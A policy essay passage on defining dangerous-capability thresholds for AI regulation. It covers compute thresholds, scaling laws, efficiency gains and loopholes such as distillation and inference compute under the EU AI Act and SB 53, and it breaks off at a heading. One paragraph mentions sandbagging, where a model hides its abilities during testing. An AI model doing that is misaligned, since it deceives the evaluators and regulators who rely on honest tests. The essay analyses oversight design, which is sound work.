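# Defining dangerous AI capability thresholds without human skill levels

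## What is a capability threshold for, and why avoid human skill levels?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability that triggers particular tests, safeguards or limits. AI companies write these thresholds into their safety policies, and some laws now depend on them. The thresholds address severe dangers: help with making biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Most AI models pose none of these dangers, and thresholds are a way to identify the few that might.

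Regulators used thresholds long before applying them to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. Like thresholds for AI, this one is somewhat arbitrary, since a bank with $249 billion is hardly different. Both are also indirect. The Federal Reserve measures assets, but its concern is the damage a bank's failure would do.

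Companies made the main public promise to set thresholds in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK Government announced that each company would publish a framework explaining when severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would count as intolerable. If no mitigation could keep the risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds.

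Each company then set its own thresholds, which are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes company thresholds that differ in scope, precision and the risks they cover. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### What happens when a model crosses the line

The mildest consequence of crossing a threshold is scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties.

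Safeguards are a heavier consequence of crossing a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes two kinds that company policies prescribe. These are tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and measures against misuse once the public can use the model.

The most serious consequence of reaching a threshold is a halt to deployment or development. Anterola and colleagues report that, of twelve company policies METR catalogued in 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such documents and found that most companies hedge significant actions such as a pause with phrases like "may consider"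 or "as appropriate".

A threshold that triggers scrutiny can be much cruder than one that justifies a halt, mainly because its false alarms do less harm. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer pays for some tests, and the matter can end when they find nothing alarming. Under the EU rule, a developer can even rebut the presumption of risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. A mistaken halt keeps a harmless and perhaps useful product off the market, so the developer will want to know what evidence supports it.

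Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a first filter has to rest on something people can measure easily and early in a model's life. They say this rules out capability tests and risk estimates as first filters, even though both track risk better than training compute does. They would also let a crude measure trigger precautionary safeguards, provided that the developer may drop them later if they turn out to be unnecessary.

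Specialists seem to roughly share this intuition. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The idea that capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards scored 1.21 on average, while using them to decide whether to pause development scored 0.50. These are opinions, mostly from people in or near AI policy, and small differences between scores mean little, but a gap this large suggests that the experts are wary of basing a pause on today's capability tests.

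### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is set on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This number doesn't measure what the trained model can do. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore equals about a week of computation on 53,000 of these chips.

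A capability threshold concerns the results a model can produce, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing working code to exploit it. Whether testers see it do this depends on both the model and how hard they try to draw out its best performance.

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, combining the probability and severity of harm, above which a company or government does not accept the risk. Whether a model exceeds it depends partly on facts outside the model, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how good the defences are, and who has access. The same model might fall below the threshold while only a company's staff can use it, but above it once anyone can download the weights.

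*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how laws might single out the most advanced models, describes compute as a proxy for capabilities, "which are in turn a proxy for risk". It warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to drift from their original purpose. But basing a definition more directly on risk means relying on estimates instead of measurements. One participant in a public consultation that accompanied the survey by Schuett and colleagues complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

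Writers use these terms in different ways. Schuett and colleagues, for example, count adequate safeguards as part of a capability threshold, and use "red line" only for a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

### The trouble with "expert-level"

A capability threshold has to specify a level of capability, and the most convenient measure is human skill. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, that risk includes "expert-level assistance" from a model to someone making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, if the harm is above a statutory minimum. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US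 order no longer in force, used a lower skill level in its definition, which covered models that could help "non-experts" design or acquire such weapons.

A threshold defined by human skill level is hard to test a model against. Drafters like this wording because most people have some idea of what an expert is, and of the damage a skilled person with bad intentions could do.

"Expert-level" is an ambiguous threshold because experts differ in what they can do. A professor of microbiology may never have handled the organism in question, while a technician who has grown it for ten years may not know how to alter it. A state weapons programme employs both, as well as engineers. It is also unclear whether "expert-level" describes the advice or the result a user gets by following it. Two honest evaluators could therefore read the same transcripts and disagree. Other terms have the same problem.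 Stelling and colleagues found company thresholds that relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Human skill levels also hide how uneven a model's abilities are. When we call a person an expert, we assume they have abilities that nobody has tested. For example, we assume that someone who knows a laboratory procedure by heart will also notice when it is going wrong. A model might answer written questions better than any specialist and still miss a spoiled culture that a second-year student would throw away. Whether it is rated "expert" or "novice" then depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to choose, but the danger depends on whether the model and its user can together complete every step that the harm requires.

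To show that a model performs like an expert, evaluators also have to recruit experts, who are few and expensive, and have them do the same tasks under the same conditions. If the tasks are sensitive, the experts may need clearance as well. The result also goes out of date, because once specialists use AI in their daily work, "what an expert can do" includes what an expert can do with AI. A model that matched experts last year may then fall short of them this year without having changed, and a legal threshold should not move for that reason.

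These objections apply to ranks such as novice and expert more than to other comparisons that involve people. For example, an uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed mildly supported (0.61) using such studies when setting capability thresholds. An uplift study still has the expense of human participants, but nobody has to decide what an expert is.

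### Three questions to put to any proposal

The first consideration is validity, or how well the measure separates models that could contribute to severe harm from those that could not. A measure can fail by flagging a harmless model or by missing a dangerous one.

Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 could contribute to severe harm, and suppose that 20 of the 100 score above some line. (The numbers are invented.)

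| | Could contribute to severe harm | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 8 caught | 12 false alarms |
| Below the line | 2 misses | 78 correctly let through |

The line catches eight of the ten dangerous models, but twelve of the twenty models above it are harmless. This may be acceptable if crossing the line only triggers more testing, since the twelve unnecessary rounds of testing come with a close look at eight models that needed one. A halt would be very hard to defend on the same basis, because twelve of the twenty developers would have to stop for no reason. The two missed models matter more than their number suggests, because nobody will examine them further unless something else brings them to notice. A first filter should therefore err on the side of false alarms.

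Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. If it is raised, perhaps three false alarms remain, but four dangerous models now fall below it. In the legal terms Heim and Koessler use, a low line may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. A participant in the consultation warned that a line set too high becomes "a decorative measure". Reducing both errors at once requires a better measure. In practice, no one has a reliable list of the models that *could* contribute to severe harm, so nobody can fill in the table with real counts, and validity has to be argued from partial evidence.

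We should also ask how gameable a threshold is, meaning how easily the developer, or the model under test, could change the measured result without changing the danger. A company games a threshold if it tests a strong model with poor tools or too little time, but not if it trains a weaker model to stay under the threshold, because that also reduces the danger. The model might also game the threshold unaided by hiding its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The surveyed experts agreed that Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, applies to thresholds (1.20). They agreed more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

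Regulatory usability is whether people can know the result in time, check it from outside, afford it, defend it in court and update it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines terms for some of these points. "Determination time" is the moment at which a quantity first becomes measurable. A rule about how developers handle training data is of little use if a developer learns only after release that the rule applied. "Measurability" includes whether people agree on how to measure, since otherwise they will argue about method instead of acting. "External verifiability" is whether anyone other than the developer can take the measurement. As a warning, the report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Widespread "null compliance" followed.

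The surveyed experts also gave their highest average rating, 1.56, to the statement that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors, out of 98 statements in all. To keep its definitions up to date, SB 53 has a state agency recommend changes to them, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggested similar tests in its comments on a draft of the California report. It wanted definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, and are clear and flexible.

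### Measures that do not begin with a person

At least five measures could replace human skill levels in a capability threshold. Legislators have most often used the first, training compute. The second is whether a model can complete a dangerous task from start to finish, and some companies already word their cyberattack thresholds roughly this way. Evaluators can test this without harming anyone in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. Anterola and colleagues propose a third measure, expected harm, for cyber and biological misuse. For automated AI research, which could worsen many risks and has no single route to harm, they propose a fourth, the speed of AI progress. The fifth is how demanding tasks can get before a model begins to fail. Evaluators rate each task by how much of a given ability or kind of knowledge it requires, using a scale with a written definition for each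 level.

| Measure | What is measured | When it is known | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total arithmetic operations in training | As an estimate before training, as a count afterwards | The developer, and firms that supply or monitor the computing |
| End-to-end task success | Whether the model completes every step of a dangerous task in one run | Once there is a model to test | Anyone with access to the model and the test environment |
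| Expected harm | Number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success, added over all scenarios | Once test results and a planned form of release are available | Anyone with the calculation, its inputs and its assumptions |
| Demand level | The most demanding tasks that the model handles reliably, on a fixed written scale | Once there is a model to test | Anyone with the scale, the rated tasks and access to the model |
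| Speed of AI progress | Whether AI capabilities are improving faster than an earlier trend | Once there are enough results to compare with the trend | Anyone, for published results; people with inside access, for unreleased models |

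## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

Training compute is the only one of the five measures that a developer can estimate before training the model. This makes it attractive to legislators, but it is only an indirect measure of the harm they worry about. A compute threshold works only while the models that took the most computation to train are usually the most dangerous.

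### Counting the operations

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually estimate the arithmetic with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the same factor of 6 for the two steps together. Running a finished model needs only the first step, so *LLMCarbon* (2023) estimates the compute at about 2 × parameters × tokens.

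Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the budget in Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That budget is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but well under the 10^26 that California's SB 53 uses, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

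Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only those active parameters when it applies the rule. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly thirty times too much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

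People also disagree about which training to count. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, for example to follow instructions. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and later developers repeat it many times. A recital of the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The choice made little difference to the total in 2024, but it makes more now because companies put much more computation into the later stages.

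### Why more compute should mean more capability

The case for a link starts with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token. Lower is better. A basic scaling law has the form

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. The larger α is, the faster the loss falls as compute grows.

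In language models, α tends to be small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found it to be about 0.054, using a version of the formula without a floor. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.054), or 0.88, a fall of 12%. Halving the loss would take about 375,000 times the compute. These small falls matter because models with a lower loss tend to do better at real tasks, such as answering questions or writing code.

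Developers trust these scaling laws enough to plan very expensive projects with them. Meta fitted its own using training runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, then extrapolated to a budget 3,800 times larger than the largest run. The result suggested a model of 402 billion parameters, very close to the size of the one Meta built. To predict how well the model would do at particular tasks, the team also had to relate loss to accuracy, which it did with the help of its older Llama 2 models. Even so, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* warns that scaling laws can be noisy and unreliable because they rest on small runs.

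Different ways of fitting the same data can also give different answers at large scale. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared methods for finding the best compute budget for a model of a given size. For a trillion-parameter model, one method gave 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and another 5.7 × 10^26. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local description of the data because the slope can change from one setting to another.

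Compute predicts loss fairly well within limits, but regulators care about harm, and loss is an imperfect proxy even for capability. Loss can fall smoothly while a model's ability to do some task jumps, or seems to jump because the test only gives credit for fully correct answers. The link from capability to risk is also loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, though they still want regulators to use it.

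### The case for using it anyway

The argument for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable, but using less compute with the same training method does make the model weaker. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or model design. Larger training runs also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. A high enough threshold therefore exempts most startups and university researchers.

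Without a compute threshold, regulators would need another way to decide which models to test. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Many startups could not afford this, though large companies could. Choosing models by their number of users is no better, because nobody knows that number until after release.

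*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds mainly for light duties such as registering a model with the government, where wrongly flagging a safe model creates only some paperwork. Keeping the duties light does not help catch dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

### Hooker's objections

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

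Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques that developers apply after the main training run, most of which add little or nothing to the FLOP count.

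These examples are partly about model size, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A small model trained on a lot of text can take more compute than a much larger one. According to figures in *UberWeb*, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Trinity Large took with 400 billion. Hooker's comparisons also tend to set newer models against older ones. They are good evidence that a given amount of compute produces more capable models each year, but weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter among models of the same age. In 2024, Transformer pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

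Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws hold for loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities do improve regularly, and code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Others improve erratically, so nobody can say at what point a model will become able to help with a weapon. Hooker adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other threshold.

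Heim and Koessler accept this uncertainty but see it as the reason for regulators to examine large models. Those models *might* be dangerous, and nobody has enough experience with them to know. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the EU's threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, and the American one covered only models beyond those. Such a threshold marks the limit of people's experience, so nobody has to predict where the danger begins. This justification holds only if regulators move the threshold as people gain experience with larger models.

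Hooker suggests making the threshold move automatically by examining roughly the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60% of median income, so that it rises with wages. Regulators would then have a fairly steady amount of work every year. But a ranking only compares models with each other, so the top group might all be harmless in some years and leave out dangerous models in others.

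Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short policy version of the same case, contrasts compute with measures that work well as thresholds, such as birth weight. Doctors have long experience of how low birth weight relates to later harm, but there is no comparable record of how compute relates to harm from AI.

### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes improving efficiency as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. As researchers find better training methods, developers need less arithmetic to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

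t = ln 10 / ln r

If the compute needed for the same work falls by a factor of 3 each year, work that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A law may easily stay in force for five years, and over that time the low end of the range compounds to a gain of about 20 times and the high end to about 4,000 times.

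| Efficiency gain per year | Time until work that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 | FLOP for the same work after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The bottom right figure, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is too low to be taken as a forecast, since training a model of 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes more compute than that. But it shows how much depends on the rate at which efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using data that ended in 2023, and efficiency at a dangerous task might improve faster or slower.

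The range is wide partly because researchers have to choose what "the same performance" means. They could hold loss or a test score constant, and they could measure it before or after fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler note that only a few papers had tried to estimate the rate.

Meanwhile, companies keep training larger models, so more of them cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Over time, a fixed threshold can catch more models that have become ordinary and well understood, while also missing models that need less compute to reach capabilities that once took a huge training run.

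As training becomes more efficient, lowering the compute threshold keeps it tied to the same capability, but also covers startups and academics who can't easily bear the regulatory burden. Raising it spares them but exempts more capable models. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold needn't fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society may also get better at defending itself.

Regulators could instead correct for efficiency by using "effective compute", the amount of compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Heim and Koessler think this is useful inside a company but advise regulators against it for now. It depends on an agreed performance test, which doesn't exist, and outsiders would need confidential details to check the figure. It also loses the main advantage of compute, since nobody can calculate it reliably before training.

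A threshold might even speed up the drift. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies one more reason to find ways to use less compute. The incentive is probably small for most of them, because they already pay for the compute they use. It would matter most to a company planning a model just above the threshold.

### What recent models suggest

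GPT-5 complicates the case for compute thresholds because it was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. Until OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, defenders of these thresholds could say that the leading companies' best models were also their largest training runs. The compute comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how companies train their models. It is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published totals for either model. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI started from a smaller model and put more effort into training after the main run. Epoch also expected OpenAI's later models to use more compute again, so GPT-5 may reflect a change of method more than a lasting trend towards smaller runs.

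In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, most of them fall below the threshold in California's law, even though Anthropic is one of the developers such laws are meant to cover.

This is Anthropic's own account, and McCandlish did not give compute totals for individual models or explain how they were counted. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their flagships, so "most" could be true even if the most capable Claude models were all above 10^26. The filter would then still catch the models that most need testing. The counting method could also put a model on the other side of the threshold, especially if the company left out later training or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

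Anthropic could afford larger training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 1% of that. Developers also use much of their compute for experiments and serving customers, which the total for the final training run doesn't include.

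### Reasoning after training

A model can also get better results without further training by using more computation on each question. It might write out its reasoning step by step before answering, or produce many answers and keep the best. Developers call this computation inference compute, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count it.

Generating text takes very little compute compared with training. By the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Writing ten thousand times as much on a single hard problem would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly one five-millionth of what its training took. Even if a law added this to the training total, the total would barely change.

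Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites an estimate that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Hooker considers this a serious flaw in compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that such gains would rarely let a model skip a whole generation, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models. They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

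That margin now looks less safe. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) presents results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which a system kept improving as its inference compute grew 10,000-fold. The essay also notes that an older model can't necessarily use that much extra compute. GPT-4 with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it unless researchers first found ways around the points where it stops improving.

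Transformer suggests counting inference compute in the law, but when training ends, a developer can't know how long the model will think, because that depends on who is using it. One customer might ask for quick answers while another lets the same model work on a single problem for a week. Transformer also mentions a fallback from earlier drafts of a California bill, which extended the rules to models as capable as those above the compute threshold. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge", and the fallback would again require the capability tests that the threshold was meant to postpone.

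### Which danger?

Even with a perfect count of operations, a regulator would be unsure what to look for. The total for Llama 3.1 405B doesn't show whether the model is better at chemistry or at breaking into computers. Models with the same total can also differ greatly in how readily they help. In Hooker's example, two models have the same FLOP count, but the one that has had safety training presents much less risk.

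Training compute is an even poorer guide to danger for specialised models. According to Heim and Koessler, AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need, so a threshold designed for chatbots will miss nearly all of them. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences to address this. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already used about six times that much compute, without clearly being riskier than earlier models.

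Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological AI tools. Researchers have published little on scaling laws for these tools, and data quality seems to matter much more than it does for general-purpose models. Training them is also so cheap that a threshold low enough to be useful would cover many developers.

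## How can a compute threshold be avoided, and how should a law set one?

A developer avoids a compute threshold by building a model as capable as those above it with fewer counted operations. This can be unintentional, because most of the methods are ordinary ways to save money. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several of these methods and proposes a counting rule for each.

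### Starting from a smaller model

A developer can train a small model, add new parameters to it and then train the enlarged version. Researchers call this model expansion. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76% of the compute. If the saving is a fraction s, a model expanded with C operations in total is about as capable as one trained from scratch with

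C / (1 − s)

Matching a model trained from scratch at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP with a saving of 76%, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP with a saving of 20%.

The 76% comes from DeiT-B, a small image-recognition model. The same method saved only 39% on BERT-Base, a small language model. Both are far smaller than the models that regulators worry about, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings, so the range is a rough guide at best.

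To stop a developer from avoiding a threshold by splitting one large run into two small ones, a law can simply add up the compute from both. If the small model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the expansion took another 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. The EU's AI Act probably requires this addition already, because it refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training.

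Adding up the compute used in each stage doesn't account for the compute saved by expanding a smaller model. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious. This seems too blunt, because an expanded model at half the EU threshold that saved only 20% is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the normal threshold. The regulator would also have to find out how each developer built its model.

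### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In one set of experiments, the best students used 60% less compute than ordinary models to reach the same performance. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for reductions of up to tenfold.

The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but this covers very little of the compute behind a distilled model. By the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token, a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens for a student, which is 8% of the EU's threshold. Training the teacher took nearly fifty times as much, and the student's developer doesn't have to count that compute even though the student benefits from it.

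Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover any student model whose teacher is above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for students. The first option is better because nobody has to estimate how much less compute distillation uses. New York's legislature tried something similar in the RAISE Act, its law on advanced AI models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes an early version that covered smaller models if they cost at least $5 million to build. In the bill's text, that figure applied to models distilled from a larger model the bill already covered.

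A rule about teachers works best when one company owns both models. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. A regulator that checks unreleased models could still catch this. The rule is harder to apply when someone else owns the teacher. Orca's developers trained their 13-billion-parameter model on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but had no official figure for the compute used to train either. If the copying happens without permission, the teacher's owner may be the only one to notice. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of legislative proposals, would give developers a channel for reporting such copying to a government agency.

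### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and artificial data

Lawmakers also have to decide how much of the compute used after pre-training to count. Counting all of it is simple but creates many trivial cases. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama at the end of 2024, and most such modifications use very little compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They get this number from a scaling law in which loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15. They treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that stands out from noise, and calculate the compute needed for it:

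0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the 0.054 from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the same calculation gives about 45%.

The rule can also change which models a law covers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 12% in fine-tuning. The total is just over 10^26, but under the 15% rule only the original 9 × 10^25 counts. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so fine-tuning can greatly improve one ability while barely changing the loss. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that sharply improved results on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. A percentage rule keeps trivial changes out of the count, but it also excludes small changes that matter.

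California counts more compute. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The statute doesn't mention artificial data. The recital to the EU's Act names artificial data and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. However, it covers activities meant to improve a model before release, so reinforcement learning probably counts there too.

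| Compute used for | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably counted | Counted |
| Generating artificial data | Counted | Unclear |
| Training another developer's model that served as teacher | Apparently not counted | Apparently not counted |
| Answering users after release | Apparently not counted | Not counted |

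Even a law that names reinforcement learning can leave unclear how much of its compute counts. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model towards what worked. Developers may discard many of the attempts, but producing them still took compute. SB 53 has no explicit rule for discarded attempts, so two companies could report different totals for the same training. Requiring developers to count the compute used for every attempt, including discarded ones, would fix this.

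Lying about the total is probably a smaller problem than honest disagreement about it. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then risk getting caught deceiving the government about its size.

### Moving the work to run time

Counting rules work worst for run-time compute, which is tiny compared with the training total. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose converting run-time compute into an equivalent amount of training compute instead of adding it to the total. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about 100 times as much training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

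For example, they estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer used 10^14 FLOP per request, the law would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, well above the EU's threshold.

A regulator would struggle to apply this because the exchange rate differs between tasks, and applying the coding rate would mean watching hundreds of much smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos think the loophole may matter less than it seems, because the developer pays for the extra compute on every request. But that cost won't stop someone who needs a model to solve just one hard problem, such as finding a way into a particular network. A law can address this better by requiring tests with generous run-time compute than by adjusting the FLOP threshold.

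### Who is covered, and who can move the threshold

The EU AI Act partly addresses models that fall below a compute threshold. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that level as a systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a very capable distilled model whatever its training compute, but only after someone notices the model.

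A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. To keep up with more efficient training, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, which is much quicker than amending the Act.

California has no comparable power to designate a model. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Those with over $500 million in revenue the previous year also have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a company can't avoid the extra duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

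By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that developers can apply before training. These criteria favour compute over capability tests.

The department can only advise, and Reason doubts that the Legislature will act on its advice each year. The review aims only to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", so the department may recommend a higher threshold even as models trained with less compute catch up. The preamble to SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and leaves them to later legislation.

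### Thresholds based on money

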